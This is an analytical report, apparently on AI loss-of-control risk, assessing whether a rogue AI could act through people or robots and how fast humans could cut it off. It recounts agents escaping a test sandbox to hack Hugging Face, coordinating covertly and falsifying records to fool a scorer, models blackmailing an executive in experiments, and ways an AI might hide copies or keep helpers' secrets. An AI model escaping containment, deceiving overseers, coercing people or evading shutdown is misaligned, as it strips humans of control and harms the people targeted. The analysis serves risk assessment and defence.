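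The maintainer's refusal is good evidence that people can resist an AI's pressure, even when several apparent colleagues support it. But reviewing suspicious changes is part of a maintainer's job, while a courier has no duty to inspect parcels. AISI said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". One careful reviewer's refusal doesn't show how often a tired or inexperienced reviewer would approve the change.

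### Threatening them

An AI without a body can still threaten to publish a secret, drain a bank account or shut down a system that someone needs. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models with access to a fictional company's email sometimes threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. The models could recognise and use leverage, but the scenario left them few other options. No real person was threatened, so the experiments don't show whether the threats would have worked.

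An AI that blackmailed people into helping it would face the same problem as a human blackmailer, whose victims want to escape. A victim can remove the threat by confessing the secret or persuading the police to protect them. The blackmailer also has to renew the threat for each new task, and a frightened helper may do the work badly on purpose. Coercion would probably be most useful for a single act by someone with unusual access, such as opening a door or approving a login. It would be far more powerful if the AI could call on people or weapons to carry out its threats, but any such scenario needs an explanation of how the AI first acquired them.

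### Willing hands may lack the skill

People willing to act for an AI may lack the skill to do so. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI advice could make up for a lack of laboratory skill. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The core sequence of tasks was to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus of a type common in gene therapy.

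Few people in either group completed the sequence. Four of the 77 with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is:

0.052 ÷ 0.066 ≈ 0.79

The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It shows that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, though their advice may still have helped.

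AI seemed to help a little. About 69% of the AI group grew the cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group generally got further through the steps of each task. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn hand movements more easily by watching than by reading.

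Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected AI to help much more. In a survey, they predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. They overestimated both the novices and the AI, which is a reason to distrust confident guesses about how much advice helps in a laboratory.

The trial doesn't measure how much later models would help. Most of its models date from the first half of 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two of the eight weeks. Newer models may make fewer of the DNA sequence errors that held participants back. Participants also had to decide what to ask, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. An AI that watched through a camera and gave continuous instructions, as in the arrangement Cotra put to Lee, would help in a different way. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which real novices would have to obtain themselves.

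An AI could avoid the problem by hiring experts, but the people skilled enough to do a dangerous step are also the most likely to recognise it. To hide the purpose from them, the AI would have to divide the work into pieces too small for even an expert to see what they were for. It would then have to join the pieces itself and deal with mistakes that nobody else understood the work well enough to notice.

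### How many helpers can keep a secret?

Suppose that a plan needs *n* helpers, and that each has the same probability *p* of reporting it to someone who can stop it. If they decide independently, the probability that nobody reports it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, a plan with 100 helpers has about a 37% chance of staying hidden (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 helpers, the chance falls to about one in 23,000.

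| Chance that each helper reports | 10 helpers | 100 helpers | 1,000 helpers | 10,000 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The result depends so heavily on *p* that the formula can support almost any conclusion about a plan with 1,000 helpers. Nobody has measured *p* for people working for an AI. The formula is more useful for comparing plans. If one plan has ten times as many helpers as another, each helper must be about ten times less likely to talk for the plans to have the same chance of staying secret.

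In the table, *p* covers the whole life of the plan, so it depends on how long the plan takes. If each of 100 helpers had a 1% chance of reporting in any one year, the chance of a five-year plan staying hidden would be only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

The helpers might not decide independently. People who share a loyalty or a false belief may all stay silent for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI's cover story is perfect, so that nobody reports, and a 50% chance that it is poor, so that each helper has a 2% chance of reporting. Each helper's average chance of reporting is still 1%, but 1,000 helpers now keep the secret about half the time, instead of once in 23,000. Contact between helpers can also make reporting more likely, since two couriers who compare their deliveries may see a pattern that neither would have noticed alone.

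Helpers who do not know the purpose of their work lower *p* further, since they have nothing obvious to report. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most did not know what they were making. The project stayed hidden from the public until the bombing of Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union had already learned of it from spies, including scientists who understood the work. The project also had guards, wartime censorship and a government that could present secrecy as a patriotic duty. An AI would have none of these unless a government was working with it.

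The authorities may not believe a helper who reports, and a call to the police about an odd delivery job may not sound urgent. If each helper had a 1% chance of reporting and the authorities acted on only one report in ten, each helper would have a 0.1% chance of prompting action, and a plan with 1,000 helpers would stay hidden 37% of the time.

People who never helped the AI can also expose it. Banks see payments, suppliers see orders, and hiring sites see the listings. Mehta and Deshkumar's seven simple rules for screening the RentAHuman listings flagged 51 abusive jobs and only one harmless one. But they developed the rules after reading the same listings, and a careful client could reword its requests to avoid them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that filters need to catch combinations of steps that each look harmless. That is hard if an AI spreads the steps across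 several sites, because each site sees only part of the plan.

### The precedent of human leaders

Human leaders do a great deal through other people, which is a reason to think an AI could too. A president can start a war without firing a weapon, and most dictators who killed millions never killed anyone in person. Leaders can sometimes act through others even while physically confined. In May 2006, jailed leaders of the PCC, a gang that grew up in São Paulo's prisons, used mobile phones to direct a wave of attacks on police from their cells.

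These cases show that a leader does not need a capable body to direct mass violence, but they are weaker evidence that an AI could take the leader's place. The PCC's leaders already had thousands of members who knew them by reputation and feared what the gang did to traitors. A president inherits an army, a treasury and a population that mostly accepts the office. People also obey leaders partly because they expect everyone else to, and they would have no reason to expect that of a new voice on the telephone.

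Luna's experience suggests that an AI may have little authority by default. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy until someone told it to look the policy up. An employee described his manager to Pirate Wires as "a damn near non-entity" and the job as the easiest he had ever had. Others called working under an AI "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. This is one shop with a few employees, run by a model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that was not among the most capable of 2026. Even so, getting people to commit crimes would take far more authority than getting them to arrive on time, which Luna failed to do.

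An AI would have some advantages over a human leader. It can talk to thousands of people at once and present itself differently to each. Copies of it could do the work that a dictator must give to lieutenants, any of whom might betray him. It also doesn't need followers to know that it exists. Human movements usually recruit by announcing a leader and a cause, while an AI could tell each helper a different story about who they are working for and why.

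That would work better for small, separate tasks than for open conflict. Soldiers who risk their lives generally want to know whom they are fighting for, and an AI that meant to kill everyone could offer them nothing once they found out. An AI that wanted power could offer its supporters a share of it, as human leaders do. Causing a disruption might take only a handful of errands, but ruling a country takes a large, lasting workforce, and Cotra guesses that keeping AI hardware running takes tens of millions of people.

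An AI could influence someone who already has a following instead of building its own. If a head of government or a general came to rely on its advice, the AI would have to persuade only that person, and thousands of subordinates would carry out the orders as part of their normal work. Few of them would have anything unusual to report. The persuasion experiments do not show how likely this is, because a leader hears from rival advisers and has far more at stake than a £1 bonus. Officers and officials might also refuse an order that would cause mass deaths, whoever had suggested it.

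## Check what robots can do without people

An AI that could use robots for physical work would not have to hire, persuade or deceive people to do it. To replace people, a robot needs control software that chooses the right movements, a body that can make them, and enough durability to keep working without people to charge it, repair it or free it when it gets stuck. A video of a robot folding a shirt may show only that its software and body can handle that particular shirt, not that the robot can keep working unattended.

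How quickly robots could improve depends on whether software or hands are holding them back. New software can reach thousands of existing machines in a day, but someone has to design and build better hands.

### Control software

Many AI-controlled robots divide the work among three kinds of software. A general AI model uses camera images to select the next action, such as picking up a cup. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, trained partly on recordings of robots doing tasks, converts that action into arm movements. Simpler software then adjusts the motors many times a second to make those movements and keep the robot balanced.

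Andon Labs, the company behind the shop with an AI manager, tested the decision-making layer by itself in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). The company gave AI models control of a small wheeled robot with a camera and a map but no arms, and asked them to deliver butter. The six tasks included working out which parcel held the butter and waiting for the recipient to confirm that he had taken it. Each model had five attempts at each task. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, while three people steering the same robot with the same tools averaged 95%. No model coped when the recipient had moved from the place marked on the map. One model approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove the robot off the edge.

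The people and the models used the same robot, so its body can't explain the gap. But the models were from autumn 2025, and progress since then has been fast, at least on work that resembles programming. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with no robotics expertise tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone, and got stuck on connecting to the robot.

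Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) let Claude Opus 4.7 try without the teams in the second phase of *Project Fetch*. In under 10 minutes, it finished the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the faster team. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. But much of the work in these tasks was connecting to sensors and writing code, and Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It got the robot into position but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back, which people steering by hand could do after some practice.

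Moving a robot's joints directly is harder still. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reported that models steering a simulated robot arm completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. No model got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. The researchers had paused the simulation while the models thought, because real-time control of a legged robot would take about 83 commands a second and the models could produce only one every few seconds. The models did much better when they could direct a controller that engineers had already trained to walk or grasp.

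OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did much better with robot arms. It succeeded 92% of the time on 100 altered versions of similar simulated tasks, compared with 11% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey by the group Grid Robotics. The table gives some of the survey's other simulation results. Most come from recent preprints, and Grid Robotics did not try to reproduce them.

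| Test | What it covers | GPT-6 Astra | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME | Handling objects when the robot has to remember something | 92.1% | Best leaderboard entry: 60.8% |
| RoboLab-120 | Handling objects at a fixed workstation | 66.3% | Best trained robot model on the leaderboard: 51.0% |
| LADDER | Tasks of increasing length | 62.0% | Trained robot models: at most 29.6% |
| RoboQuest | Searching and working in kitchens | 23.2% | A trained robot model almost never succeeded |
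| RobotWorld | 84 tasks with many kinds of robot | 19.0% | None of five models solved 63 of the tasks |

Astra did well on some workstation tasks but badly when it had to search or control unfamiliar kinds of body, and it solved none of RobotWorld's 11 locomotion tasks. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) found that it succeeded 22.5% of the time on a workstation test called RoboDojo, about 3 percentage points more than the best public robot model, but did worse on tasks that needed memory, precision or many steps. It showed some ingenuity in one task by moving the camera on its free arm to see past the tube it was holding. Later reports give Astra as much as 85% on RoboDojo with better tools and about a page of guidance for each task, so any single score reflects the help a model received as well as its ability.

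Many of these simulations pause while the model thinks, which no real workplace does. Grid Robotics cites a test on simulated city routes in which eight models had a safe success rate of 19.8% on hard routes with pauses and 0.7% without them. Astra's score fell less in another test, from 23 of 54 tasks solved with pauses to 17 without. On a real arm, AI agents needed about 30 minutes for a task that takes a person 20 seconds. At that speed, an AI would need about 90 arms to match one person working the same hours. That might be fast enough to move boxes in an empty warehouse, but not to stop a pump from overheating.

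Robots have also tended to do much worse in conditions that differ from their training. In real-robot trials, *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) found that π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence, completed a three-step task 87% of the time in familiar conditions and 52% of the time when the robot, workspace or object positions changed. Another model's success at folding towels fell from 67% to 43%.

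General models may cope better. When *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) randomised the scenes in a simulation, π0.5's score fell by 19 to 32 percentage points, depending on the type of task, while the average scores of three general models changed by no more than 8 points. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a model trained only in simulation succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot it had never used, while the same model without the training failed every time. With so few trials, the true success rate could be from about 41% to 77%, and the model had practised the same two tasks with a different simulated robot. Still, a scenario set even a year from now should not assume that robots can't work in a new room.

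It also shouldn't rely on the models to refuse. Grid Robotics reports a study in which six leading models refused 72% of harmful requests made in text, but only 18% when controlling a real robot.

### Hands and touch

In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that companies were training humanoid robots on the wrong data. AI could learn to recognise speech and images from huge collections of recordings, he wrote, only because engineers already knew how to capture sound and pictures and pick out the useful parts. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch, so companies that train robots on videos of people's hands leave out much of what the hands sense.

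A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. He also argues that robot hands are mechanically inadequate. Most still have two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s, and nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Brooks has built robots for decades, but he also runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, and its customers and investors might prefer humanoids.

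The match experiment supports him less than it first appears, because the woman did light the match. Unlike a robot, she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice, but losing the most sensitive part of her touch only made her slow and clumsy. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, the moderator mentioned a related reply. Self-driving cars make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes by adding lidar and radar, and a robot hand might similarly combine a pressure sensor with infrared.

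Some robots have handled objects without touch sensing. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the lack of force and touch data, and praises Holson's list of 15 everyday challenges for humanoids. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson admits that he "wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators". He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both using cameras.

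*Where Autonomy Works*, a report by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the average success rate on the company's challenge tasks at about 52%. The robot was about five times slower than a person at using a key, and the company did not show it opening any other lock. Cameras can evidently replace some of the information that touch provides, but a repair robot that fails half the time would probably break many servers.

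Cotra thinks the robot's brain is the main bottleneck, as it was for self-driving cars. Companies already make thousands of humanoids a year, so if she is right, better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. She is less certain about hands, and would like to know whether engineers could build a great one for $100 million or don't know how. Lee thinks today's robot hands are far worse than human ones, particularly at picking something up without crushing it. He puts even more weight on energy use, reliability and the cost of repairs, since a human body can work for decades and a cut finger heals by itself.

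One way to test these views is to have a person control the robot remotely. If the person can make it do a job that it fails at under software control, the body is good enough and the software is at fault. That was the case in *Butter-Bench*, but its robot had no hands. Remote operators also struggle with jointed hands, because they feel little or nothing of what the robot touches and can do little more than open and close its fingers. The robot company Galbot found in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) that Astra made useful decisions about tasks but had trouble coordinating fingers around an object. Cotra's view therefore fits carrying, sorting and folding better than it fits delicate repairs.

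Robots' poor hands may matter less if their surroundings can change. Lee suggests that people could redesign machines with bigger knobs so that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots could operate them. An AI that controlled its own buildings could do the same, but it would first need robot hands good enough to rebuild the equipment.

Brooks also warns that full-sized humanoids with legs are dangerous to stand near when they fall, because they balance by using powerful motors to correct each wobble. This is a serious obstacle to selling home robots. It would not deter an AI that didn't care about injuries, although a robot damaged in a fall would still need repair.

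### Working prototypes and working fleets

Factories had about 4.66 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most repeat programmed movements in one place. An AI that took over a welding arm could ruin car bodies or injure someone nearby, but it could not send the arm to repair a generator. Humanoid robots could in principle walk to the generator, but they are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025.

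Humanoid robots in factories mostly do one repetitive job. Figure, an American manufacturer, said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over about 1,250 hours of running time. The forearm failed most often. Rivière and Denain report that the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs, with a claimed success rate of 99%. These are the companies' own figures.

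Elsewhere, robots are much better at moving around than at working with objects. Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that robots were already in commercial use for delivery, inspection and warehouse transport, and for picking items in warehouses designed around the robots. Most other handling remained in the laboratory. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes driverless vehicles as an exception to the difficulties robots have in unstructured surroundings. An AI that needs something carried or photographed therefore has much better options than one that needs something built or repaired.

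Two of the tasks that Rivière and Denain examined resemble the work of keeping an AI running. No robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a standard computer case, where space is tight and it is hard to see. The most advanced furniture-building robot they found could position planks for a simple shelf, but a person had to drive the screws. Both findings predate Astra, but its release did not change the robots' hands.

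A robot that succeeds 99% of the time can still need someone nearby. Suppose a warehouse robot picks up an item every 10 seconds, or 360 an hour. It would fail 3.6 times an hour at 99% reliability, and about once every three hours at 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan robot picks and stows thousands of kinds of items, but calls a person when it cannot handle one. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the right container.

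Lee became cautious about such machines after delivery robots spread more slowly than he had expected. About six years before his debate with Cotra, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots were delivering lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still rare in most places. Lee does not think the company lacked any important technology. He suspects that the robots needed too much repair and human attention for a business with thin profit margins, though he admits he doesn't know exactly why growth was slow.

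Driverless taxis took a similar path. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly a decade ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining failures would take to fix. The cars now work, but Waymo still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to use them. The cars also need people. In early 2026, Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants respond to requests from the cars but don't steer them. When a blackout in December 2025 put out traffic lights in San Francisco, so many cars requested confirmation at once that some stopped in the road. Waymo has also paid delivery drivers to close doors that passengers left open, because a car can't leave with a door open.

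A rogue AI in control of such a fleet could block a city's streets for an afternoon without these helpers, but it would need them, or something to replace them, to keep the cars running for a week.

Lee imagines a humanoid whose elbow motor wears out after a week. Suppose an AI had a million of them, and each weekly breakdown took a technician four hours to repair. The repairs would take 4 million hours a week, or 100,000 technicians working 40 hours each. If the robots could do the work themselves at a fifth of human speed, they would need:

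4 million × 5 ÷ (1 million × 168 hours in a week) ≈ 0.12

Repairs would take up about 12% of the fleet's time, which an AI could tolerate. Frequent breakdowns alone would therefore not stop it if its robots could replace an elbow motor and it had a supply of motors. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech has a humanoid that can swap its own battery, but replacing a worn joint is much harder, and making the new motor requires a factory.

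### Laboratories and factories with few people

An automated laboratory avoids many of the problems of robot hands because its designers choose the equipment and containers and decide where everything goes. In the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robot arms mix powders, heat them and examine the results with X-rays, while software chooses the next recipe. In 2023, its developers reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists disputed whether the laboratory had identified the materials correctly and whether they were new. People still had to supply the starting powders and deal with faults.

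Some commercial laboratories accept instructions over the internet, so an AI could order an experiment without owning a robot or directing a novice. This could weaken the limit that Hong and colleagues found when novices attempted laboratory work with AI advice. But the equipment supports only certain procedures, and the laboratory's staff prepare materials, maintain the machines and can check orders.

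Nearly unstaffed factories have existed for decades. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build other robots since the early 2000s, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. Engineers call this "lights-out" manufacturing because nobody on the factory floor needs to see. The term usually describes particular production lines or shifts. Outside those hours, people deliver materials, replace worn tools, inspect products and fix faults the machines could not clear.

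For the dependence argument, the number of people inside such a factory matters less than how long it can run before someone has to go in. A factory that can run unattended for 30 days would be very useful to an AI planning a month-long operation, but an AI with no people left would need the factory and its suppliers to keep running indefinitely.

### Reading a robot demonstration

A robot's success rate can leave out a lot of human work. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that researchers also report how often they reset or reran the robot, how much setup it needed and when somebody had to intervene. Without that information, a viewer can still check several things.

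| What to check | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who was controlling the robot | A person may be making the decisions from another room | 1X began taking orders for a home humanoid in 2025, with staff available to steer it through chores it could not yet do |
| How many attempts it took | A video may show the one success | The base model in the two-armed robot test failed all 30 trials |
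| Whether the setting was familiar | Practice in one room may not carry over to another | π0.5 fell from 87% to 52% when conditions changed |
| How much time it had | Extra time can turn failure into success | Grid Robotics reports one RoboDojo score that fell from 47.1% to 1.0% under the test's normal step limit |
| Who decided that it had succeeded | AI agents often report success too early | One system's score fell from 83.2 to 63.5 when it could no longer see whether it had succeeded |
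| How long it ran between repairs | A short video cannot show wear | Figure released an uncut hour of a humanoid sorting parcels |

Even an honest run of successes may prove little. If a robot completes 20 attempts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, because a robot that failed 14% of the time would get through 20 attempts about once in 20 tries:

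0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even a small failure rate per step makes a long job likely to fail. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, will finish a 20-step repair on only 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). Figure's parcel-sorting robot also succeeded about 95% of the time, but it recovered from most of its errors. It worked at roughly a quarter of a person's speed, so in a 20-hour day it would do as much as a person does in five hours, provided it didn't break down.

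## Test whether people could cut the AI off in time

An AI's dependence for survival protects people only if they withdraw its power, chips or network connections before the harm is complete. Waiting for the hardware to fail is no use, since chips can run for years. Somebody has to switch the AI off, which involves four stages:

1. Detect: somebody notices the activity and recognises it as a problem.
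2. Locate: somebody works out which AI is responsible and which machines it is running on.
3. Decide: a person with the authority to stop it accepts the cost of doing so.
4. Act: staff shut down every running copy and make sure that none restarts.

If each stage begins when the previous one ends, people prevent the harm only if:

time to detect + time to locate + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is complete

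The stages can overlap, because an engineer may disconnect a suspicious program before knowing what it is. Cutting the AI off late can also help a lot if it stops an attack halfway.

### How long it took OpenAI

The best evidence on these delays comes from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. One of the few services they could reach was Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They exploited flaws in it to get online, then used login credentials people had left exposed on the internet.

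The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in an earlier training run reached the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, a team at OpenAI noticed some disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop |
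| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July agents were back on the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
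| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the attack |
| 20–29 July | OpenAI stopped the test and then the models, shutting down the last known version on 29 July |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to recognise it as its own, and did so partly by luck. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. Until then, the two companies had been investigating the same incident separately.

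The most damaging delay came earlier, when people were deciding how to respond. By 27 June, OpenAI had detected the activity and knew which test was causing it. Stopping the test then would have ended that run two weeks before the attack. The people who saw the alert judged it less serious than it was, so better sensors would not have helped. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communications even after the July outage.

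The repair on 5 July also failed to address the models' tendency to look for other routes. Staff closed the route the agents had used and removed a shared password, then restarted the tests. The agents found another route within about a day.

The attack moved much faster than the response. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In the busiest period, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in.

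OpenAI did not stop the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after the morning of 12 July because many agents had reached the end of their runs and the rest were finding little of use. The agents' time limits did more to end the intrusion than OpenAI's staff did. An AI without such limits, or with a goal that took longer to achieve, could have continued the attack through the following week.

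### How far the case can be generalised

The incident may make shutdown look harder than it usually is. OpenAI had switched off safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. Its closest monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, covered internal coding work more than research tests. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

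That claim is plausible but comes from the company itself, and nobody can rerun the incident to check it. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Meeting both targets would take about an hour, while the agents needed 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's servers. But the targets help only if the software flags the right behaviour and staff treat the alert as serious, which they did not do in June.

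The incident was also easier to catch than a deliberate escape would be. The agents were trying to get a passing score on the test, and many of them had an impossible task. They tampered with records of their actions, but in the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. About 7% of the transcripts contained some successfully falsified records. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which the new monitoring relies on. An AI that was hiding from its developers would have more reason to disguise it.

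The outside investigators also cannot establish how well OpenAI responded. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. They spent six days at the company and did not assess how it had detected or investigated the incident. The delays in the table therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's own account, though that account reflects poorly on the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from it that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

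### Other late discoveries, and the pauses

The nine days were not unusually long. OpenAI learned only in August that its agents had entered an Australian government portal on 18 June, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests dating back to April, though it may have found some of these breaches before disclosing them. Still, both companies had full access to their own records and a strong interest in detecting such breaches.

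After discovering its agents' link to Hugging Face, OpenAI acted quickly on what it could see. Within the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. The same day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved and models derived from it. Staff then found another version from the same family, which they shut down on 29 July.

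These measures stopped the models they were aimed at, but they did not prevent another escape. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September, an agent in a later training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. It is too early to tell whether the September pause has solved the problem.

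### Known data centres and scattered copies

OpenAI could stop the July agents because their models ran on its own computers. The agents had placed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds, but those commands came from the models at OpenAI. Switching off the models would have left the program without new commands.

Vox notes that current models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. Their developers know which ones and can withdraw the models from all of them. Copies that an AI has placed on machines unknown to its developer are much harder to stop, because they would keep running even if every official data centre were switched off.

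The UK institute AISI has separately tested the skills an AI would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power and copying its weights to another machine. Models improved greatly at simplified versions of these tasks between 2023 and 2025, but AISI cautioned that the models were unlikely to manage the whole process in real conditions. A real provider may check a customer's identity, demand payment or notice unusual traffic, and the AI would have to deal with all of this undetected. The models tested are now old, and the Hugging Face attack showed that newer agents can get into outside servers. However, entering a server is easier than installing a large model on it and keeping it running.

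A simple calculation shows what defenders would face if an AI did succeed. Suppose each copy makes *g* new copies a week on average, and defenders then remove a fraction *d* of the total. The number of copies a week later is:

N(next week) = N × (1 + g) × (1 − d)

The number of copies falls only if *d*, the share removed each week, is greater than *g* ÷ (1 + *g*), where *g* is the number of new copies each copy makes per week. If each copy makes one more every week, defenders have to remove over half of all copies weekly. Removing 75% a week would reduce 1,000 copies to about one in ten weeks, while removing 40% would let them grow to about 6,200 in the same time.

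The limited supply of suitable machines would slow this growth. The largest models need servers with several expensive AI chips, and the owner of such a server is likely to notice if it becomes busy or the electricity bill rises. Most phones and laptops could not run one of these models at a useful speed, but they could store parts of it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes an AI that hides pieces of its weights on many ordinary devices and restarts after people relax their emergency measures. The paper acknowledges that running a model across such devices might be extremely slow, but storing it there would be enough for the AI to return later.

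The paper therefore distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from acting freely, from threat neutralisation, which removes the danger before people restore normal services. If people restore the network while a copy is still hidden, they may have to start again against an AI that has learned from its first attempt. Replacing all the affected equipment would make it nearly certain that the AI was gone, but according to the paper, probably no society would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

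### RAND's options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three drastic measures a government could take against a rogue AI that has spread around the world or soon will. Vermeer assumes that the AI poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government, and that it might be able to function without human maintainers. He considers only measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

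The first is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But the pulse is that strong only near the point beneath the explosion. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce a field above 75% of the maximum over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

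150,000,000 × 0.10 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

He calls this an extreme, notional example. The real number would be higher if the affected areas overlapped, and lower if weaker pulses were enough or the targets covered less land. The explosions would also need to be spaced out, because each one temporarily alters the atmosphere in a way that weakens the next pulse.

The world's nuclear arsenals contain thousands of weapons, so their number is not the main obstacle. It is highly uncertain whether the electromagnetic pulses would work. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside it about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The pulses could also wreck power grids, harming both the AI and the people trying to fight it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for success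 could be met together.

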